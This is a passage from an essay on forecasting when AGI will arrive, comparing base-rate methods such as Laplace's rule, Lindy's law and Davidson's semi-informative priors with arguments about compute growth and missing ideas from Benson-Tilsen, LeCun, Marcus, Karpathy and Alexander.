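Bouchard then supported the intuition with slower cases. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition system that showed its power. In 2024, Yann LeCun said his 2022 research plan would need "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, who co-wrote his own plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance that we would understand intelligence by 2030. Bouchard thought even these estimates were probably optimistic, because AI researchers had been wrong before about radiology and self-driving cars.

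Byrnes pointed out that Sutton did not seem to think AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. Bouchard had already noted that Sutton may not have meant "build" by "understand". Byrnes answered the argument from failed predictions by saying that a sceptic in 1900 could have dismissed powered flight for the same reason. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Past failures are a reason to trust the next prediction less, but they don't make the opposite prediction reliable.

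The most important disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes agreed that an approach takes far longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. But he argued that researchers may have been working on the right approach for a decade or more without anyone noticing, in which case much of that time has already passed. A forecast therefore depends on how long the approach needs after it stops being obscure. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?"

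That answer is hard to reconcile with a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032. Bouchard pointed out that the 0.1% was for AGI by any route, that the post gave no number for the development of a new paradigm, and that whether the right one already exists is "basically unknowable". But the chance of AGI by any single route can't be higher than the overall 0.1%. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody has already found the right approach, the chance of that approach becoming AGI by 2032 must be at most 0.5%. The historical cases are not enough evidence for a number that low. Even if one new approach in five succeeded within seven years, four randomly chosen approaches would all miss that deadline 41% of the time.

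Bouchard also cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it, and concluded that guessing probabilities for it is nearly pointless. That objection would apply to the post's own 0.1% as much as to anyone else's 20%.

Byrnes's starting point of about 50-50 is also weakly supported. He justified it by saying that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. The same could be said of three years or thirty, and the probability can't be 50% for all of them. His comparison with language models gives him some evidence for seven years, but he chose the most successful paradigm in the field's history. He also said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "<20%" instead of "<0.1%". His objection is therefore an argument against extreme confidence, and a forecaster who gives 2% or 5% with some evidence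 can accept nearly all of it.

### Long medians and confident long views

Byrnes's own median for AGI is somewhat later than 2032, so he is not defending a short forecast. He objects to Bouchard's certainty. The demand for reasons applies to other long forecasts only if they also put very little probability on the next ten years.

Many long forecasts leave room for early arrival. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median arrival date 40 years away implies a 16% chance within ten years, and a median 100 years away implies 7%. In 2021, for example, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, put about 50% on transformative AI by 2060 and more than 10% on its arrival by 2036. Telling such a forecaster that AI might come soon is pointless, because the forecast already allows for it.

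Giving the next ten years only a 1% chance requires much stronger assumptions. If the yearly chance is constant, the median would have to be about 690 years away. A forecaster who wants to keep the median at 40 years must instead believe that the yearly chance is tiny now and will rise sharply later. If the curve is bell-shaped, its 80% interval runs only from about 24 to 57 years from now, a width of 33 years. Every interval in Epoch AI's 2023 summary was at least 50 years wide, so this forecaster is claiming to know the date more precisely than those forecasters did.

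Such confidence can be reasonable if the forecaster knows of a step that must take a long time. A survey of neuroscientists that Bouchard mentions put the first emulation of a mouse brain at around 2065 and of a human brain at around 2125. Someone who trusted those dates and believed that emulating a human brain was the only way to AGI could consistently assign almost no probability to AGI in the next ten years. The disagreement would then be about whether AGI requires emulation. Bouchard doesn't claim that it does, and uses the dates only in a hypothetical scenario.

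### Who has to make the case

Critics can answer that most decades have not transformed the world, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the next one to do so, and a low probability needs no defence until they supply evidence.

Karnofsky took this objection seriously because it had once been his own reaction. He suggested that a claim seems "too wild" when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. A founder may have excellent reasons for thinking that her startup will become the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none do, so she has to show what makes hers different.

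He then applied the test to his own claim that this is the most important century in history, which he gave a 15–30% chance of being true. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly picked century has between a one-in-1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky argued that this century isn't a random pick, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He also thought it reasonable to expect humanity to found a lasting galactic civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries. That gives each of those centuries about a one-in-1,000 chance of being the decisive one, which he admitted was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

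Evidence can overcome a starting probability that low. To get from one in 1,000 to one in ten, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 110 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if the claim is true, would be enough. Critics can dispute whether the evidence about AI is that strong and whether its parts are independent, but they have to examine it before they can say it falls short.

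The size of the burden also depends on the period used for comparison. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year over the past 200 years, which makes a sudden explosion of growth seem very unlikely. Over the past several thousand years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky didn't think the longer record settled the matter, and he said the steady growth of recent centuries made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. Both comparisons use real history, and a critic who calls rapid change unusual has chosen the more recent one.

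The rule about unusual claims can also count against a confident long view. In the 1988 dialogue, the Yudkowsky character says that anyone who claims to predict some new aspect of the far future has a lot of scepticism to overcome. He is thinking of Moravec's date, but someone who is 99.9% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next seven years is also predicting the timing of a new technology. He adds that two years before flight and nuclear weapons arrived, people were still saying they were fifty years away. A prediction that no asteroid will strike this decade is easier to justify, because the conditions that make strikes rare hardly change from one decade to the next. The money and computing power going into AI have been growing quickly, so past decades without AGI are weaker evidence about the next one.

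The critics can't simply default to current opinion either. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that it was premature to call the question settled while the markets and most of the field disagreed, at least on whether AGI had a 10% chance. Experts can be wrong, but Bouchard's forecast is unusual compared with theirs.

Defenders sometimes lower their burden of proof by changing the question from when AGI will arrive to whether we should prepare for it. Byrnes compared ignoring a risk because it may not happen to putting a space heater next to the curtains because the house may not burn down. He thought that a 10% or even 1% chance of disaster could justify precautions. Bouchard correctly replied that the date and the need to prepare are separate questions, since someone could favour preparing now for AGI that is 50 or 100 years away. Showing that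 a critic hasn't ruled out a 1% chance may be enough to justify work on AI safety, but it isn't a reason to raise a forecast to 40%.

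## Whether forecasts should count years or research inputs

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on anyone's opinion can start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s and haven't succeeded. Each failed attempt is a reason to think the next one is less likely to succeed, but how strong a reason depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting each calendar year as an attempt gives about 70, while counting each year of one researcher's work gives far more, most of them recent.

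### Laplace's rule and Lindy's law

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, can also estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

If every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and we know nothing about *p*, then by the principle of indifference we spread our belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. For any given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. Similarly, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* trials will fail after *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

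Most accounts date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *n* is 70 if we count years. The chance that the next ten years also fail is 71/81, so the chance of success is 10/81, or about 12%.

This answer depends slightly on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at one in three. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because the first starts by assuming that every probability of an earthquake per decade is equally likely, while the second assumes this of the probability per year.

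The disagreement disappears if we cut time into ever shorter slices. With *k* trials a year, Laplace's rule puts the chance of no event in the next *t* years, after *s* years without one, at (*ks* + 1)/(*ks* + *kt* + 1). As *k* grows, the ones stop mattering and the *k*s cancel, leaving

P(no event in the next *t* years) = *s*/(*s* + *t*).

This is Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Setting *t* equal to *s* gives one half, so a wait that has lasted 70 years has an even chance of lasting at least another 70. For AI, the chance of arrival within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the median arrival year is 2096.

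### The same ignorance on a different clock

Sevilla and Erdil's version gives the same answer whether we count in years, months or days, because changing the unit multiplies *s* and *t* by the same number. But it gives a different answer if we count research effort instead of time, because a year of AI research today involves much more effort than a year in the 1960s.

Suppose the total research effort ever spent on AI grows by 10% a year. In ten years it will be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, times what it is today. If we apply Lindy's law to effort instead of years, *s* is the effort so far and *s* + *t* is the total in ten years. The chance of another decade without success is then 1/2.59, so the chance of arrival within the decade is about 61%. The median arrival date is when the total has doubled, a little over seven years from now, in 2034.

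The forecaster in both calculations knows only that AI hasn't arrived yet. Counting years gives 12% and counting effort gives 61%, much as van Fraassen's factory example gives different answers for length and volume. Anyone who calculates a base rate from "seventy years of failure" has chosen the measure that gives the lower probability, and the reply to the critics rightly calls this a choice.

But forecasters can test both measures against the past. In 1966, ten years after the Dartmouth workshop, Lindy's law applied to years would have given a 50% chance of AI within the next decade. Repeated every ten years, the forecast would have fallen to 33%, 25%, 20%, 17%, and finally 14% in 2016. Under these forecasts, the chance that AI would not arrive in any of the six decades was one in seven. If research effort had grown by 10% a year throughout, Lindy's law applied to cumulative research effort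 would have given 61% every time, and that chance would have been about one in 300.

Someone who thought the years clock and the effort clock equally plausible in 1966 should now consider the years clock about 43 times as likely. That leaves a 2% probability for the effort clock, and the combined forecast for the next ten years is about 14%. The effort clock's 61% forecast shows how much the choice of clock can matter, but that clock would have been wrong in every decade so far.

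Counting years has a poor record too, since it implied an even chance of success by 1976. Both versions start out far too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that if the people at Dartmouth had used Laplace's rule, they should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule usually overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it gives them an even chance at the first step.

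### Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson tried to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and whether AGI existed. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive.

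In Davidson's framework, a forecaster has to choose when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson mostly uses Laplace's setting for the last choice. With that setting, if the first trial had a 1/*N* chance of success, the chance falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2.

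The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimates it from four groups of past cases, and thinks that none of them provides strong evidence:

- He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the fields that failed, he suggests a 25% chance of success within a century, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300.
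- Scientific fields were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. Davidson expected fewer than one of them to arrive within a decade, so he thinks the probability should be below 1/100.
- Assuming that two past developments changed work and society as much as AGI would, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. This group has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least relevant.

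He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. At 1/300, the 64 failed years up to 2020 are unsurprising, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

Davidson then defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, instead of treating every researcher-year as equally likely to succeed. He does this because research workforces grew exponentially over the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate, which suggests that each advance takes more work than the last. Under this definition, a field whose total research grows by the same percentage every year gets the same number of trials every year, just as it would if he counted years.

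Counting research inputs makes a year of AI research worth more than one ordinary year only if AI research grows faster than research usually does. Davidson treats 4.3% a year, the average growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as normal. For AI he uses 11%, close to the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the 20 years before his report, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones.

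He also tries a clock based on computing power, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. His results are probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
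| A 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that success was hardly possible before about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Earlier failures are then little evidence about the future, which raises the estimates from the faster clocks most. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. The central curve reaches only 20% by 2100.

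Forecasting from computing power also requires an assumption about how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. Davidson uses about five, because OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. If the largest training run cost $100 million by 2036, his central assumptions would give a 7% chance of AGI by that year. The chance would rise to 13% if a doubling of computing power were worth as much as a doubling of research, and fall to 4.4% if it were worth a tenth as much.

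### The priors in 2026

Davidson's formula is easy to bring up to date. With his central first-trial probability and 70 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. If AI research still grows by 11% a year, his research clock gives about 5%. The rules differ much less in how well they fit the past than in their raw form:

| Rule | Chance of arrival in the next ten years | Chance it gave to no arrival between 1966 and 2026 |
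|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, counting years | 12.5% | 14% |
| Lindy's law, counting effort that grows by 10% a year | 61% | 0.3% |
| Davidson's central case, counting years | 2.6% | 84% |
| Davidson's central case, counting 1% increases in research | 5% | 69% |

Rules that gave AI little chance did best on this test, and a rule that AI will never arrive would have scored perfectly. The test can therefore provide evidence against a clock that gives AI a high chance, but it can't show that a cautious clock is right. The record also barely separates Davidson's two cautious clocks.

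Davidson argues that 64 years of failure aren't strong evidence against AGI coming soon, because a low first-trial probability makes those failures unsurprising. He also concludes that anyone who put AGI's arrival by 2036 below about 5% had to believe that, before research began, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. The lowest first-trial probability he thought he could easily justify was 1/3,000, which gives a 0.2% chance of AGI within seven years if trials are counted in calendar years. Bouchard's estimate for 2032 is lower still, at under 0.1%, so it needs support from something other than the field's record, such as his demanding definition of AGI.

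The priors leave out how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. Systems have improved a lot since then, so the same omission may now make the figures too low.

The growth rates have changed too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000-fold in six and a half years. Davidson's cautious case assumed that the largest training run would take from 2020 to 2036 to grow that much. Global capacity isn't the same as the size of the largest run, but the comparison suggests that compute is growing much faster than his model assumed.

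### Running through the possible levels of input

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that developers were moving through the levels of computing power that AI might need about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. He cited Epoch AI data showing that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude (tenfold increases), perhaps 24, since 1952. A little more than half of that growth took until 2010, and the rest took only about 13 years.

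Shulman thought AI was unlikely to need less computing power than a tiny fraction of an insect's brain, and he found it hard to believe that engineers couldn't do better than a brute-force copy of evolution. In the 2000s he would have spread his belief roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. By his estimate, the current scale-up would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years or so. A forecaster who starts from that even spread, and thinks AI will be possible eventually, should then put about half of their probability on AI arriving during this scale-up.

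Shulman's forecast depends heavily on his range having an upper end. Lindy's law, applied to orders of magnitude of computing power, gives a lower probability because it sets no upper end. Developers have covered about 25 orders of magnitude so far, and ten more years of doubling every seven months would add 5.2, which gives a 17% chance of arrival in that time. Spreading belief evenly over about ten remaining orders of magnitude, as Shulman's "half" implies at the current pace, gives 52%. Both forecasts measure progress in computing power and assume the same growth.

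There is a good case for an upper limit on how much computation AI will need. Under Lindy's law, there is a 50% chance that AI needs at least another 25 orders of magnitude. Even starting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, that is more than 10⁴⁸ operations. Davidson cites Ajeya Cotra's estimate that all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution was about 10⁴¹ operations. It would be strange if engineers needed ten million times as much as evolution did.

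Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answers that Shulman's argument is valid only if every input that AI needs is growing. He thinks the supply of computer chips is growing much faster than the small number of people capable of original work on the ideas AGI requires. Many new AI researchers are scaling up or applying existing ideas, and they tend to think alike. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones, so adding people hardly speeds up their discovery. In his dialogue with Demski, Benson-Tilsen treats the ability to gain original ideas as what would make an AI an AGI.

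He also doubts that computing power could replace the ideas. He accepts that a big enough simulation of evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing, because designing a simulated world in which intelligence evolves is a hard conceptual problem. He thinks Shulman's range still has an upper end, but that having that much computing power would not be enough by itself.

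With Davidson's central first-trial probability, the research clock gave a 7.9% chance by 2036 if AI research grew by 11% a year. If the research that counts grew by only 3% a year, it would give 3.2%, less than the calendar clock gives. Somebody who agrees with Benson-Tilsen can therefore use an input clock and still get a low probability. The dispute is over which input is scarcest, and fast growth in computing power can't settle that.

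### What favours each clock

Years are easier to count than research inputs, because estimates of research effort and computing power require decisions about what to include. Davidson advises giving a measure less weight the more speculation it involves. He also warns that a forecaster who estimated the first-trial probability from other fast-growing fields has already allowed for growth, and would count it twice by switching from years to research inputs.

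Counting every calendar year equally leads to absurd results. Davidson considers someone who starts counting in 5000 BC because people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies. Seven thousand years of failure then reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%, however easy one first thought it would be. This treats a year in ancient Mesopotamia as if it were as good an attempt at AI as a year in the 2020s, so even someone who wants to count years has to consider what people did in them. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to between 1% and 7%.

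Shulman argues that progress depends on how many people work on a problem, not only on how much time passes. That seems right for AI, where one team can test a new architecture while another looks for a cheaper way to train an old one. It is less convincing for discoveries that must happen in sequence. It is probably best to count percentage increases in research inputs, which gives more weight to busy years without treating the millionth researcher-year as equal to the first. In Davidson's report, switching from years to such a measure typically doubled to quadrupled the probability, a large effect but much smaller than the jump from 12% to 61%.

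A comment below the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes counting the people who are interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of all the people who ever ask the question live within one doubling time of AI's arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect AI soon. The arithmetic is the same as for the 61%. Most people who reasoned this way would be right, because most of them would live shortly before AI arrives. But everyone who did so in 1966 or 1996 was wrong, and we can't tell from the argument which group we are in.

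### When the inputs stop growing quickly

Demski expected the yearly chance of AI to fall once computing power stops growing quickly, and counting research inputs instead of years makes it possible to calculate how far. In an interview published in August 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord names 14 common mistakes in forecasting AGI, including the assumption that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Part of the past growth came from companies spending more and from chipmakers switching existing factories to AI chips. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. Developers are also running short of human writing, because each year's new books and papers add little to what already exists.

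Suppose a forecaster spreads belief evenly over ten remaining orders of magnitude of computing power, and computing power keeps doubling every seven months until the end of 2030. After that, spending stays flat, and computing power grows only as fast as it gets cheaper. Davidson assumed its price would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, which gives 33% growth a year. The yearly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't arrived yet, would drop from about 6% in 2030 to 1.6% in 2031.

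If the fast growth never stopped, the same forecaster's median would be 2036 and the 90% date 2044. With the slowdown, the median moves to 2054 and the 90% date to 2086. The slowdown doesn't change the probabilities up to the end of 2030, so the same even spread can produce both a fairly high chance of AI in the next few years and a long tail.

A hiring freeze would have a smaller effect, because a constant staff still adds to total research every year. If research effort grew by 10% a year until 2030 and then stayed at that level, the 61% chance for the next ten years would fall only to about 56%. But the yearly chance would keep falling, from 9% now to about 3% by 2050, because each year's work would be a smaller share of all the work before it. Davidson's research clock slows for the same reason.

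Ord adds that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, this may mean AGI needs further conceptual breakthroughs. In that case, forecasts would need to count Benson-Tilsen's scarce input, and they would move later than the slowdown in computing power alone implies.

Forecasters who count research inputs therefore need to state how long they expect the growth in those inputs to last. In the example above, the near-term probability is 52% if computing power keeps doubling every seven months until 2036, and 28% if the doubling stops at the end of 2030. Someone who expects AI within ten years because of the current pace of growth, without saying that the pace must continue into the 2030s, has left out an assumption that accounts for almost half of the 52%.

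## Whether something essential is missing from current AI

Growth in computing power is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive if current AI lacks something that more computing power can't supply. Many people who expect a long wait think current AI has such a gap. They tend to argue that AGI is decades away because AI still can't really do some particular thing. This argument combines three claims: something essential is missing from current AI, scaling up today's methods won't supply it, and finding it will take decades.

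A forecaster who bases a long timeline on a missing ingredient must assume that current AI lacks something essential, that larger models won't acquire it, and that researchers will take a long time to discover it. If nothing essential is missing, only engineering remains. If larger models would acquire the ingredient, much as larger language models learned to translate without special training, AGI could arrive as soon as developers can afford a large enough model. If researchers have to discover it but do so in four years, AGI could still arrive within ten.

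Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, is only 73% sure of all three together. The other 27% is the chance that at least one claim is false, though that wouldn't always bring AGI quickly. If it would bring AGI within ten years in half of those cases, a forecaster who gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in that time must be at least 99.3% sure of each claim.

People who expect AGI soon can also assume, without saying so, that nothing essential is missing. Steven Byrnes, who doesn't expect large language models to lead to superintelligence, complains that many AI safety researchers agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if no such change will happen.

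### A sequence of missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the most developed case for long timelines. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, and the chance of it arriving in the 45 or so years after that at 40–45%. His median was about 2075, with a long tail beyond it. By AGI he means a system that could affect the world as much as humanity does, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out and then building what it has learned to build.

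He expects humanity to reach AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. Researchers already have some, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors). He thinks others are still missing, "though not super strongly". He thinks more people and chips can do little to speed up the discovery of these missing ideas.

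Benson-Tilsen's evidence that something is missing comes from how language models handle concepts. A person who understands a concept can reshape it to fit a new situation. He thinks a language model's concepts are partial and fixed, so that beyond a point people can easily pass, it can no longer recognise or use a new analogy. Further training adds more partial concepts, but they come mostly from the training data and take far more examples than a person needs. He expects this to remain true even if developers kept training a model while people used it.

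People who expect scaling to be enough often cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have outperformed attempts to program human knowledge into machines. Benson-Tilsen accepts the lesson but points out that somebody still has to find the general methods.

He has much less evidence that finding the missing ideas will take decades. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, and that the remaining ideas could be only a couple of decades away. His 3–10% would have been lower, but he raised it to allow for mistakes in his picture of the problem. In his 2025 dialogue with Demski, he still thought researchers lacked several important ideas. His forecast is therefore long but not confidently so, and he openly states the premise behind it.

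### LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack something essential. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs on that claim, and the company raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he explained what he thinks is missing. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which works because there are only so many words and a model can give each a probability. A model can't do that for the next frame of a video, which has too many possible versions and too many details that nobody could predict.

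LeCun's alternative is a "world model" that discards unpredictable details and forecasts only what remains, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. A system with such a model could predict the results of possible actions and search for a sequence that reaches a goal. LeCun says that a pure language model does no such search, and that systems that generate many answers and keep the best one do a very primitive version of it. He also lists persistent memory among the requirements in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

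LeCun told Manyika that machines will certainly match people at some point, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". In 2024 he estimated that his own research plan would take at least a decade, but in the June 2026 remarks that Observer quotes, he ruled out only the following year. He is also inconsistent about whether scale could supply what is missing. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that training language models would never produce human-level intelligence. By June he conceded that better language models could be one way past the limits of current systems, though "kind of a slow way". The same Fortune article gives Demis Hassabis's estimate for human-level AGI as five to ten years, and the end of that range overlaps with the beginning of LeCun's.

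Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else. He has long argued for symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules. Symbolic AI is older than deep learning, so on his view researchers already have both parts but lack a good way to combine them. It is therefore hard to say how long the search has lasted or how much of it remains. A forum commenter gave a figure of about twenty years for him and LeCun, but that is second-hand.

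Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, has changed his mind the most. In an October 2025 interview he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, "just don't work". He blamed several shortcomings, including their inability to keep learning from experience after training (continual learning), and thought fixing them would take about a decade. But The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 夕小瑶科技说's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

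Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May 2026. In October he said the most advanced AI could help finish in weeks work that had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He badly underestimated how soon agents would be useful for programming, but this doesn't show that he has dropped his ten-year forecast, because that was about agents that could replace an employee, and he hasn't given a new date for AGI. In January he was still complaining that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask for clarification when they should. A month later, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he said agents still needed human direction, judgement and taste.

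All four men think, or recently thought, that something is missing, but their estimates of the time needed to find it range from about ten years to about fifty. Even if they are right that language models are not enough, they could still disagree about the next decade.

### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can never become AGI, AGI need not be far away. He asks how large the missing advance has to be. He argues that AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with language models and the transformer, the network design behind them. On that view, AGI needs a new advance about as important as the transformer.

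Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, nine years ago. Under Lindy's law, a wait that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting nine more, which implies a 50% chance of another advance as large by 2035 and a 25% chance within three years. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. People who expect language models to become AGI often think it will take about that long, so he concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss the chance of AGI in the next few years.

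This argument counts calendar years, although many defenders of short timelines object when sceptics do the same. Counting research effort instead would raise the chance of an equal advance within three years from 25% to about 36%, if annual effort has been growing by 10% a year and continues to do so. Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly, and he treats the law as an upper limit on the wait.

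But he also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, many of the additional researchers aren't looking for one and shouldn't count towards the search. Benson-Tilsen likewise objects to counting researchers who scale up and apply existing ideas. Alexander answers that if scaling stalls, the companies will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have until one works. That assumes the right proposal already exists, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

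Alexander's list of landmarks includes a much longer wait, between the multi-layer perceptron (a neural network with several layers) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied Lindy's law in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark by 1979. It took another 34 years. Under the law, a wait at least that long had a 21% chance, so this isn't strong evidence against the law, but it shows how wide the forecast is.

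The calculation also assumes that one advance is enough. Benson-Tilsen expects several, and LeCun speaks of a few. If *s* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of at least *k* more in the next *t* years is

P = (*t*/(*s* + *t*))*ᵏ*.

For one advance, this is Lindy's law. With several independent advances, each of which researchers have been seeking for *s* years, the chances multiply. The same formula holds if the advances come one after another at a constant but unknown rate, because an early advance is a sign that the rate is high, and this makes up for the shorter time left for the others. With *s* at nine years, it gives the following results:

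| Advances needed | Chance within three years | Chance within ten years | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 2048 |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 2061 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 2074 |

Benson-Tilsen suggested something similar, saying that if he modeled his forecast, he would start by mixing Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to occur at a steady rate. He doesn't say how many ideas he expects, but assuming four advances are needed gives an 8% chance within ten years and a median of 2074, very close to his own numbers. His forecast therefore amounts to expecting about four more advances as important as the transformer. Bouchard's figure of under 0.1% within seven years would require nine such advances.

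A forecaster who doesn't know how many advances are missing should average over the possibilities. If every number from one to five is equally likely, the chance within ten years is 21%, and about half of that comes from the case where one advance is enough. Sceptics who argue for a much lower chance therefore need evidence that one or two advances won't be enough, which is harder to get than evidence that current systems fall short.

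These are probabilities for the ideas, not for a finished AGI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. LeCun told Manyika that an idea can take anywhere from five to thirty years to turn into an industry, as deep learning did. He also recalled that companies adopted deep learning quickly once it worked, with nearly every mobile phone system using a neural network within 18 months of the first papers applying it to speech recognition. If developing the new ideas into AGI takes three years, they have to arrive within seven, and the chances for one, two and three advances fall to 44%, 19% and 8%.

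### How the named ingredients have fared

Critics have often named abilities that AI lacked, and some built tests for them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 because he thought AI could store skills but not acquire new ones efficiently. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

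GPT-3 scored 0% on these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Chollet was right that something was missing and that larger language models weren't supplying it. But training models to reason through problems step by step raised the score, and that method arrived within about five years of the test.

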